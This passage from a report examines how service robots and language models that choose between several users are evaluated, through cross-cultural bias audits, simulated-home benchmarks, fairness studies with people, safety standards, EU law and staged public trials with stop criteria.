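The audit's weakest point is option order. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status. To check for bias, Ng and Kasneci subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every result, and tau hardly changed. But subtracting the same amount from every result can't reverse the order of the countries, so tau was bound to stay almost the same. The check would have missed a bias toward option A that was stronger in Japanese than in English. Ng and Kasneci leave a full test with swapped options to future work. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test based on a video game about androids, avoids the problem by presenting every possible order of the options equally often.

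### Whether the benchmark is fair

People may spare a younger person in a crash because that person has more years left to live. That reason doesn't apply at an information desk, where Bob may have the better claim to be served first because he tires sooner. People in a country could strongly favor sparing the young in crashes and still expect them to let older people go first in a queue.

Ng and Kasneci acknowledge the risk that a tool that works in one social setting may not fit another, which researchers call the portability trap. They reply that only the order of the countries has to carry over, not the strength of their preferences, because both situations involve choosing between people when not everyone can be helped. They concede that they can't verify this assumption. Researchers could test it by putting the nine scenarios to people in all four countries.

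Even then, the results would be weak evidence about ordinary queueing, because two of the scenarios involve a risk of permanent lung damage and who asked first doesn't matter in any of them.

A country's average is also a poor guide to the preferences of the people a robot serves. If 69% of Japanese choices spared the larger group, 31% did not, and a robot in a Tokyo airport will serve many travelers from elsewhere. The participants were volunteers on a website in 2016 and 2017. Ng and Kasneci answer that they use the averages to describe how models differ, not to prescribe what a robot should do. They add that the data may reflect existing power structures and that operators should consult local communities and respect anti-discrimination law.

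This answer is sound, but it limits what a low tau can mean. In all four countries, people on balance preferred to spare the larger group, so a robot that always helped the larger group would follow the majority everywhere and still score 0. A robot that chose at random between the CEO and the homeless patient would also score about 0, and a hospital might well prefer it to one that favored CEOs more in Mexico than in Japan. Ng and Kasneci say they are concerned with how strongly a model favors one side, since a robot that always favors the larger group may neglect minorities.

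Repeating one fixed scenario is an indirect way to measure how much weight the model gives to the number of people helped. A tester could instead increase the need of the single resident with dementia step by step until the robot helps that resident rather than the other three. The level of need at which the decision changes would show this weight, even if the model gives the same answer in all 100 runs of each version.

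### Newer models in simulated homes

The audit ran in April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the four it tested. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models' choices in the Moral Machine are closer to people's. Newer models might therefore do better, although a model can match people's general preferences and still treat every country alike.

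The audit would be hard to repeat exactly. One model ran under the name "mistral-large-latest", which refers to whatever version is newest. Another, reported as DeepSeek R1, ran as "deepseek-chat", which was then DeepSeek's name for a different model, V3. A tester should record a fixed version, and a mall should require its supplier to announce any change.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in a fuller setting. A model controls a robot in a simulated home, where it sees images, remembers earlier conversations, speaks and moves objects, while another language model plays the residents. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes, including 100 designed around several people with different knowledge or wishes.

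| Model | All episodes passed | Several-people episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 77% |

GPT-4o, which was also in the 2025 audit, failed partly because it often wrote a reply without using the command to speak it. But even when Kim and colleagues scored only whether the robot tried to do something appropriate, GPT-4o succeeded in 40% of the episodes with several people, compared with 90% for GPT-6 Astra.

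The right answer in these episodes is often a compromise. For example, one resident is sitting in the living room with a cold and has asked for no air conditioning there. Another feels hot and asks the robot to turn it on. The robot can pass the test by offering to cool the second resident's own room. A language model has an advantage here because the mall robot's rule could only choose between the two requests.

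GPT-6 Astra's six-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 may be chance, because each model apparently ran each episode once, and with 100 episodes the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Kim and colleagues also designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, which excludes cases like Alice and Bob's, where reasonable people disagree. The model's thinking takes no simulated time, so the test doesn't penalize a robot for keeping Bob waiting while it deliberates.

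Another of their tests is useful to a mall that wants to set its own priorities. They took 11 episodes about a family's New Year customs and reversed the house rules, for instance so that children were served before elders instead of after them. Seven models had passed a total of 57 attempts at these episodes under the original rules, and 56 of those passed again under the reversed rules. In the one failure, the model used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory. Current models can follow a clear rule about whom to serve first even when it contradicts custom, at least in these few episodes.

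Smaller models may not follow instructions about which values to prioritize. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models that robotics researchers commonly use, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 8,707 artificial household scenes. In one, a robot finds water spilled in a hallway and a woman crying beside it, and must decide what to do first. By default, the models favored safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritize a value that conflicted with their default choice, they picked a matching action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The instructions were also more abstract than "serve children first", so model size may not explain the whole difference. Training one of the smallest models on such scenes raised its success in these conflicts from 18% to 78%.

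Tests in text can't replace tests with images. Li and colleagues gave 12 older models a dilemma as a short text, then a matching one in a game with pictures, dialogue and a memory of the story. Nine models' choices changed significantly. The pictures may not be the cause, since the game also added dialogue and memory, but a robot that passes a written test still needs to be tested on the same choice using images from its camera.

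A designer can also limit the language model to interpreting what people say. When Erik explains his situation, the model would record that he is looking after a vulnerable adult, and the robot would apply a written rule with a condition for carers to choose between him and Bob. The robot would be less able to find compromises, but the tester could check the rule in every case. The tester could also use the paraphrases, translations and repeated runs to measure how often the model records the wrong status.

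## What simulation cannot show, and the tests with people that follow

A robot that passes every simulated test described so far may still make choices that users dislike. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A simulation contains only the needs, facts and reactions that its makers put in.
2. Its expected answers come from preferences that people state in advance.
3. People can judge a decision differently once they have lived through it.

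If the simulation omits a need, or if people's judgments change with experience, a pass doesn't show that users would approve of the robot. A missing need can make a pass misleading even when everyone's stated preferences are reliable, and changing judgments can do so even when the simulation leaves nothing out.

### How far the argument holds

The first premise is true, but a simulation can still reveal unforeseen consequences of what its makers put into it. For example, the early-yielding robot hit pedestrians most often, though nobody programmed it to do so. A simulation can't account for what its makers left out, however, such as the needs of Erik's mother.

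The second premise gives the two negotiating robots too much credit, because no real user stated the preferences used in their tests. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks they gave their personas may be biased. Without profiles from real users, they also couldn't assess whether people would accept the system or what social effects it might have, and they plan experiments on both. Reichert and colleagues say that hand-made profiles may limit how far their results apply outside the simulation, and they call user studies a natural next step.

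Some expected answers come from the law or safety rules rather than from stated preferences. A tester could also ask people after a real encounter whether the robot chose well, and use their answers to test the next version in simulation. This would narrow the gap between stated and experienced judgments, but only for encounters like those people have already had.

Reichert and colleagues say they used simulation because they needed known answers and because it is standard in robotics, where it allows controlled experiments before deployment. Memon and colleagues describe their tests as preparation for studies with people. These are good reasons to simulate first, but passing a simulated test doesn't show that people would approve of the robot's decisions.

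A tester learns more from a failure than from a pass. If the robot abandons Mia in simulation because the program gives her a score of 0, a robot running the same program in a mall will abandon her too. A pass is still useful, because if Alice later objects to a real decision, the tester already has good reason to think the program read her ranks correctly and can look for the fault in the rule or the profile.

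The third premise is a claim about people, so it needs evidence from people.

### A prediction of fairness that people didn't share

*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulation's prediction of fairness with users' ratings. A simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating tasks to two teammates. One version of the robot maximized the team's output, while the other tried to be fair by balancing the amount of work each person got that matched their skills and the amount that matched their preferences.

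The researchers simulated 500,000 teams and kept the 7,072 in which the fair version beat the efficient one by the widest margin on their fairness formula. Six people then worked with both versions, each with a teammate modeled on those teams. The teammate was a program, but participants believed it was a person in the next room. The simulation predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for the fair version, but participants gave it 3.33 on average. They rated it higher than the efficient version, which averaged 2.67, but didn't consider it fair.

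Participants agreed with one of the principles behind the formula, but didn't think the robot followed it well. After working with the fair version, they rated the statement that working on what you are best at is a fair way to contribute 6 out of 7 on average, but rated the robot's fairness in this respect only 3.67. The most skilled people wanted more of the work they did best, while the formula was designed to even it out. Earlier research had supported this kind of balancing, but its participants judged the team as outside observers. Participants also considered how difficult the tasks were, which the formula did not take into account.

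The formula has another weakness that more simulation would not reveal. It adds the imbalance in skill to the imbalance in liking, so the two can cancel out. If one person gets most of the work they are good at and the other gets most of the work they like, the result can score as perfectly fair.

Chang and colleagues then redesigned the robot to balance the work people liked in proportion to their skill and to give more weight to output. They also told participants what each version considered. Seven new participants rated the redesigned robot 5.00 for fairness. But the efficient version's rating also rose, from 2.67 to 4.86, although its goal had not changed. Most of the improvement may therefore be due to the explanation, the different participants or the different teams.

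With six participants, one person who changes a rating from 1 to 7 moves the average by a full point. Every participant also worked with the efficient version first. *When Should Robots Intervene?* had a better design for this. Half of its 32 participants started with each version, so the researchers could check the effect of order, and they found that it made little difference.

### Fairness during and after an encounter

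*The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, presented in March 2026) measured how people's judgments change while a robot divides its help. In the first of two studies, 40 people played the video game Space Invaders against a robot while a second robot, Nao, helped both sides. Nao helped the players equally in one of the three rounds, and in the other two it favored one player during either the first or the second minute. After each round, participants watched a recording and rated how fairly Nao had treated them, from 1 to 5, at the beginning, middle and end.

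When the bias came early, ratings fell from 2.88 to 1.92 and recovered only to 2.22 after Nao began helping equally. When it came late, they fell from 3.25 in the middle to 1.82 at the end. An earlier paper on the same experiment, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, also reports ratings of each round as a whole:

| Nao's help | Average of the three ratings | Rating of the whole round |
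|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 3.35 | 3.48 |
| Biased in the first minute | 2.34 | 1.60 |
| Biased in the second minute | 2.63 | 1.63 |

Participants' ratings of whole biased rounds were closer to their rating of the worst moment than to the average. If this also holds in a mall, a robot that guides Alice well for nine minutes and then leaves her may get little credit for those nine minutes. Participants also rated Nao's fairness similarly whether they or the other robot benefited. People may be less even-handed when their rival is a person.

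The second study addressed this by having 36 pairs of people play side by side. Each person could earn two dollars by reaching a target score, and a robot announced how it would divide its help between them. The researchers counted both equal help and help for the weaker player as unbiased. A biased robot spent 50 seconds of each minute helping one person. The biased robot's fairness ratings averaged 3.05 after the first minute, 3.17 after the second, and 2.38 after the third, when players had also learned whether they had won the money.

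Ratings also depended on what people had expected. At the end, people who had expected unbiased help rated a biased robot 2.11 on average and an unbiased one 3.85. Among people who had expected bias, the gap was smaller, at 2.66 against 3.43, and could have been due to chance. The averages for biased robots combine players who gained with players who lost, so they don't show how people judge a robot that has favored someone else over them.

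Although these were short games with small prizes, they show that people can rate the same allocation differently depending on when the researcher asks, what they expected and how things turned out. Bob may sincerely want parents to go first and still feel wronged if the pharmacy closes while he waits. The simulation records a match and ends his case as soon as the robot chooses Alice.

### A carer and a patient who disagree

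Research on robots whose two users have conflicting preferences has produced methods for choosing between them but little evidence of what the users think of the choice. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a robot that gives older adults physical tests and must decide whether to repeat a test that went wrong. Its designers worked out the robot's decision for every combination of possible arguments instead of asking users to judge its decisions.

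When the patient wanted to repeat the test and the carer didn't, the robot sided with the carer in 92.2% of 128 combinations. When the carer wanted to repeat it and the patient didn't, the robot sided with the patient in 83.2% of 262,144 combinations. The robot mostly avoided repeating tests because many combinations included a risk of falling. These percentages don't show how often each combination occurs in a clinic, or whether a patient who wanted an accurate result would accept the refusal. The designers also warn that giving more weight to carers' health arguments could systematically favor carers over patients' autonomy.

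Civit, Stower and colleagues list other ways to handle such conflicts in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*. The robot could wait for the users to agree, alternate between them, look for a compromise or discuss the matter with them. The paper leaves open how each approach affects users' trust and their relationships with each other. As of May 2026, user studies of the argument-based system were still planned, according to Civit's *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026).

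### Imagined, virtual and real choices

Psychologists have compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what they actually do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know this. Of those who faced the choice, 84% pressed the button, and 66% of those who imagined it said they would. Participants' answers to other written dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

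Later experiments used real shocks and human victims. Participants could either let two people receive a painful shock or give the shock to a third person. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier account of this research, reports 438 participants.

About a third of participants changed their decision when they faced the same choice a second time, mostly to share the harm fairly. The mall robot's rule ignores past decisions, so if Alice wins a conflict with Bob today, she will win the same conflict tomorrow. Users may eventually feel that it is Bob's turn, but they cannot express this in their profiles.

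The gap between what people say they would do and what they do can be even larger in virtual reality. The 2016 experiment *Virtual Morality* used a dilemma in which pushing one man to his death saves several others. Of the people who read about it, 20% considered the push acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed him. A later experiment summarized in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* found a gap in the same direction, whether or not participants had drunk alcohol.

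But the gap doesn't always appear. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a virtual-reality study in which 90% of participants diverted a runaway trolley toward one person to save five, much as people do in written versions. Bostyn also says in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* that hypothetical judgments remain crucial to the field, but that research relying on them alone may miss important causes of real behavior.

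This evidence supports the third premise as a claim about what can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would happen in a mall, where the stakes are much lower. The participants also made the choices themselves, whereas a robot chooses for Alice and Bob. The fairness experiments are closer to Alice and Bob's situation, but nobody has yet published a study in which real users state their preferences and then experience the mall robot's decisions.

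### When users want the wrong thing

The robot could treat someone unjustly even if users approved of every decision. Suppose most users of a mall rank disabled people at 1, but Carla, who is disabled, ranks them at 3 and people with a small child at 5. If a parent interrupts her, the parent gets the robot because Carla's rankings favor the parent 5 to 3. If she interrupts a parent who ranks small children at 4 and disabled people at 1, that parent keeps the robot. As long as disability is her only condition, users who rank it at 1 and have a condition of their own will never give way to her, even though she gives way to others. The match rate would still be 100%.

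There is still a serious case for robots following their users' moral beliefs. If there is no universal ethic, as Memon and colleagues argue, a robot that ignores those beliefs just follows someone else's. Users may also know more about their own needs than designers do. For example, Bob can tell the robot that he would rather wait than be treated as frail.

Lena Fiedler of the Berlin Ethics Lab argues in AI Laws' *What's appropriate?!* that a widely accepted norm can still be oppressive, and that robots shouldn't follow such norms blindly. Adapting to each person doesn't solve the problem. A robot might address elderly women in German but assume that a person of color speaks English. This may be designed to help, but it stereotypes people.

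People also have to write the fixed protections, and they can make them too strict. Applying an existing framework, Fiedler suggests that robots shouldn't analyze personal data to change how they behave toward individuals. Read strictly, this would stop the mall robot from using the fact that Bob is elderly or that Alice has a child. But Fiedler also wants robots to support people's unique needs, which is difficult if they aren't allowed to take those needs into account.

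A better approach is to fix a few protections and let users' preferences decide the rest. The mall could forbid the robot from putting anyone last because of disability or ethnicity, limit how often one person can lose the robot's help, and require it to stay with a lost child. Lawyers and the groups at risk should help write these rules, since a majority of users may not see the need for them. A tester can then check the rules in simulation.

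### What standards and law require

Four documents are especially relevant to a European developer, and a high match rate is not proof under any of them that a robot is ready for the public. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, mainly concerns physical harm. Under its 2014 edition, wrong autonomous decisions count as a hazard, and manufacturers should consider differences in users' experience and physical condition. The standard's methods for checking safety include practical tests, measurements and observation of the robot in operation. A simulation can help developers prepare these checks but doesn't replace them.

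BS 8611, a British guide revised in 2023, covers ethical hazards such as deception and loss of trust. It lists validation with users as one way to check that a safeguard works, but it is not a basis for certification.

The EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to address the psychological stress people may experience when they share a space with a machine.

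The EU AI Act classes systems that prioritize patients for emergency care as high-risk, but it probably wouldn't class a mall guide that way just because it chooses between shoppers. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, which they can partly do in simulation. They must also consider the likely effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as triage and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so developers need to check the current dates. Since February 2025, the act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behavior in seriously harmful ways.

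Traffic rules can also affect the design of a trial. Fiedler notes that robots in traffic may use sound signals only as warnings, so a robot on the street needs a special permit to say hello. Without a permit, a street robot that explains aloud why someone has to wait could break the law.

### Five tests with people

After simulation, each test should bring the robot closer to real use while limiting the harm that a mistake can do.

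| Test | What it adds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Review by affected people | Needs and options that the designers missed | How people react when the robot leaves them |
| Video or virtual reality | The encounter from one person's point of view | The costs of waiting, and reactions to a physical robot |
| Human-operated robot | Unscripted reactions to a physical robot | Whether the program works |
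| Supervised laboratory trial | Reactions to the robot's own decisions | Behavior in crowds and over months of use |
| Limited public trial | Real errands, bystanders and repeated use | Very rare failures, or results in other places |

The review should include people who are likely to lose the robot, such as carers, and people who don't have the app. Researchers can show them complete cases with the robot's decisions and ask what is missing. Erik would probably notice at once that the robot ignores his mother. Reviewers should also consider alternatives such as calling a staff member, because some conflicts need a second helper more than a better ranking.

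Participants in a video or virtual-reality test should take the place of one of the users, Alice or Bob. Someone who watches both from above judges as an onlooker, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that onlookers and the people involved can disagree about fairness. *Goodness behind a wheel* argues that virtual reality provides context and emotion that written cases lack, and avoids differences in how people interpret the text. However, *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, concedes that its video-based interaction doesn't fully capture what happens in real settings.

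In the third test, a hidden operator controls a real robot, a method called Wizard of Oz. People can respond in ways that nobody programmed. Bob might say, "Take her first, I'll sit down," which would settle the conflict without any ranking. The operator should first respond freely, so the designers can see what people ask for. The operator should then follow the program's decisions, so the designers can see how people react to them. Participants should learn afterwards that a person controlled the robot and be able to withdraw their data.

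The laboratory trial can test the third premise directly. Participants first judge several written cases. A week later, half of them live through one of the cases with the robot, and the other half judge the same case on paper again. The paper group is necessary because some people change their answers to close cases even without the robot. If 14% of the paper group and 30% of the robot group changed their minds, the researchers would need about 105 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

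Researchers should ask for ratings when the robot makes its choice, when the person finally gets help, and again the next day. They should also report results separately for people the robot served and people it left waiting.

The public trial could start on one floor during quiet hours, with a staff member close enough to stop the robot and help anyone it leaves. Real use reveals problems that designers may not have thought to simulate. In a study of a guide robot for blind people, the robot got stuck on slanted walls and mistook queues for crowds, and visitors who didn't speak the local language ignored its requests, according to a summary in A11y Paradise's *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*. A robot that mistakes a queue for a crowd may lead its user past people who were there first, which is unfair even if it chooses perfectly between registered users.

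Over the weeks of the study, participants also became more willing to let the robot ask for help and ask people to move. Judging by the published statistics, the study seems to have had only about six participants, but a one-day trial would not have shown this change.

People need a way to complain without the app. Staff, a phone number and a printed notice would let Gita complain too. The robot also has to keep enough information to answer a complaint. The mall robot deletes the data of whoever it doesn't choose, so the information needed to explain why it left Bob may be gone by the time he asks. A short record of the decision, the conditions that affected it and how long he waited would solve this, if he agrees to it and the mall deletes it after a fixed period. The explanation he receives should not reveal Alice's conditions.

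### Children and people with dementia

A parent or guardian has to give permission for a child to take part, and the child should agree as well. The researcher can ask in simple terms, such as "The robot might go away and help someone else first. Do you want to try it?" If the child says no or becomes upset, the session ends, even if the parent has given permission. Researchers should not frighten a real child to test the lost-child case. An adult actor can play Mia in early trials, and children can later take part in short waits with a parent in view.

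A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself mean that someone can't consent. Researchers should explain the trial simply, at a time of day when the person is usually alert, and check that they understand what they are agreeing to. If the person can't decide, the law in most countries requires a representative or another authorized person to be involved. Even then, researchers have to treat turning away from the robot or becoming agitated as withdrawal. Someone who knows the participant should be present to recognize less obvious signs. The participant's usual care must never depend on taking part.

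An ethics committee should review these arrangements before anyone takes part. When developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, the AI Act requires that participants give informed consent and can leave at any time, that vulnerable people have suitable protection, and that staff can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Passers-by in a mall can't all sign a consent form, so notices should tell them about the trial before they reach the robot, and there should be a route that avoids the robot. The robot should not store images of people who haven't agreed.

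### Reasons to stop

Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide what would stop it, while nobody has a reason to excuse a bad result. The trial should stop immediately if the robot injures someone, leaves an at-risk person alone, ignores an emergency or doesn't respond to the stop button. It should pause for review if the robot keeps choosing other people over one group with similar needs, if several people report distress, or if staff often have to overrule the robot's choices.

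A person independent of the development team should have the authority to stop the trial. After a stop, the team should reproduce the failure that caused it in simulation, correct it and repeat the earlier tests that the correction affects.

A trial in which the robot never leaves anyone at risk is weak evidence of safety. If the robot leaves someone at risk in one of every 1,000 conflicts, a trial with 200 conflicts has an 82% chance of ending without a single case. Supervision and the complaint system therefore have to continue after the trial, even if nothing has gone wrong.
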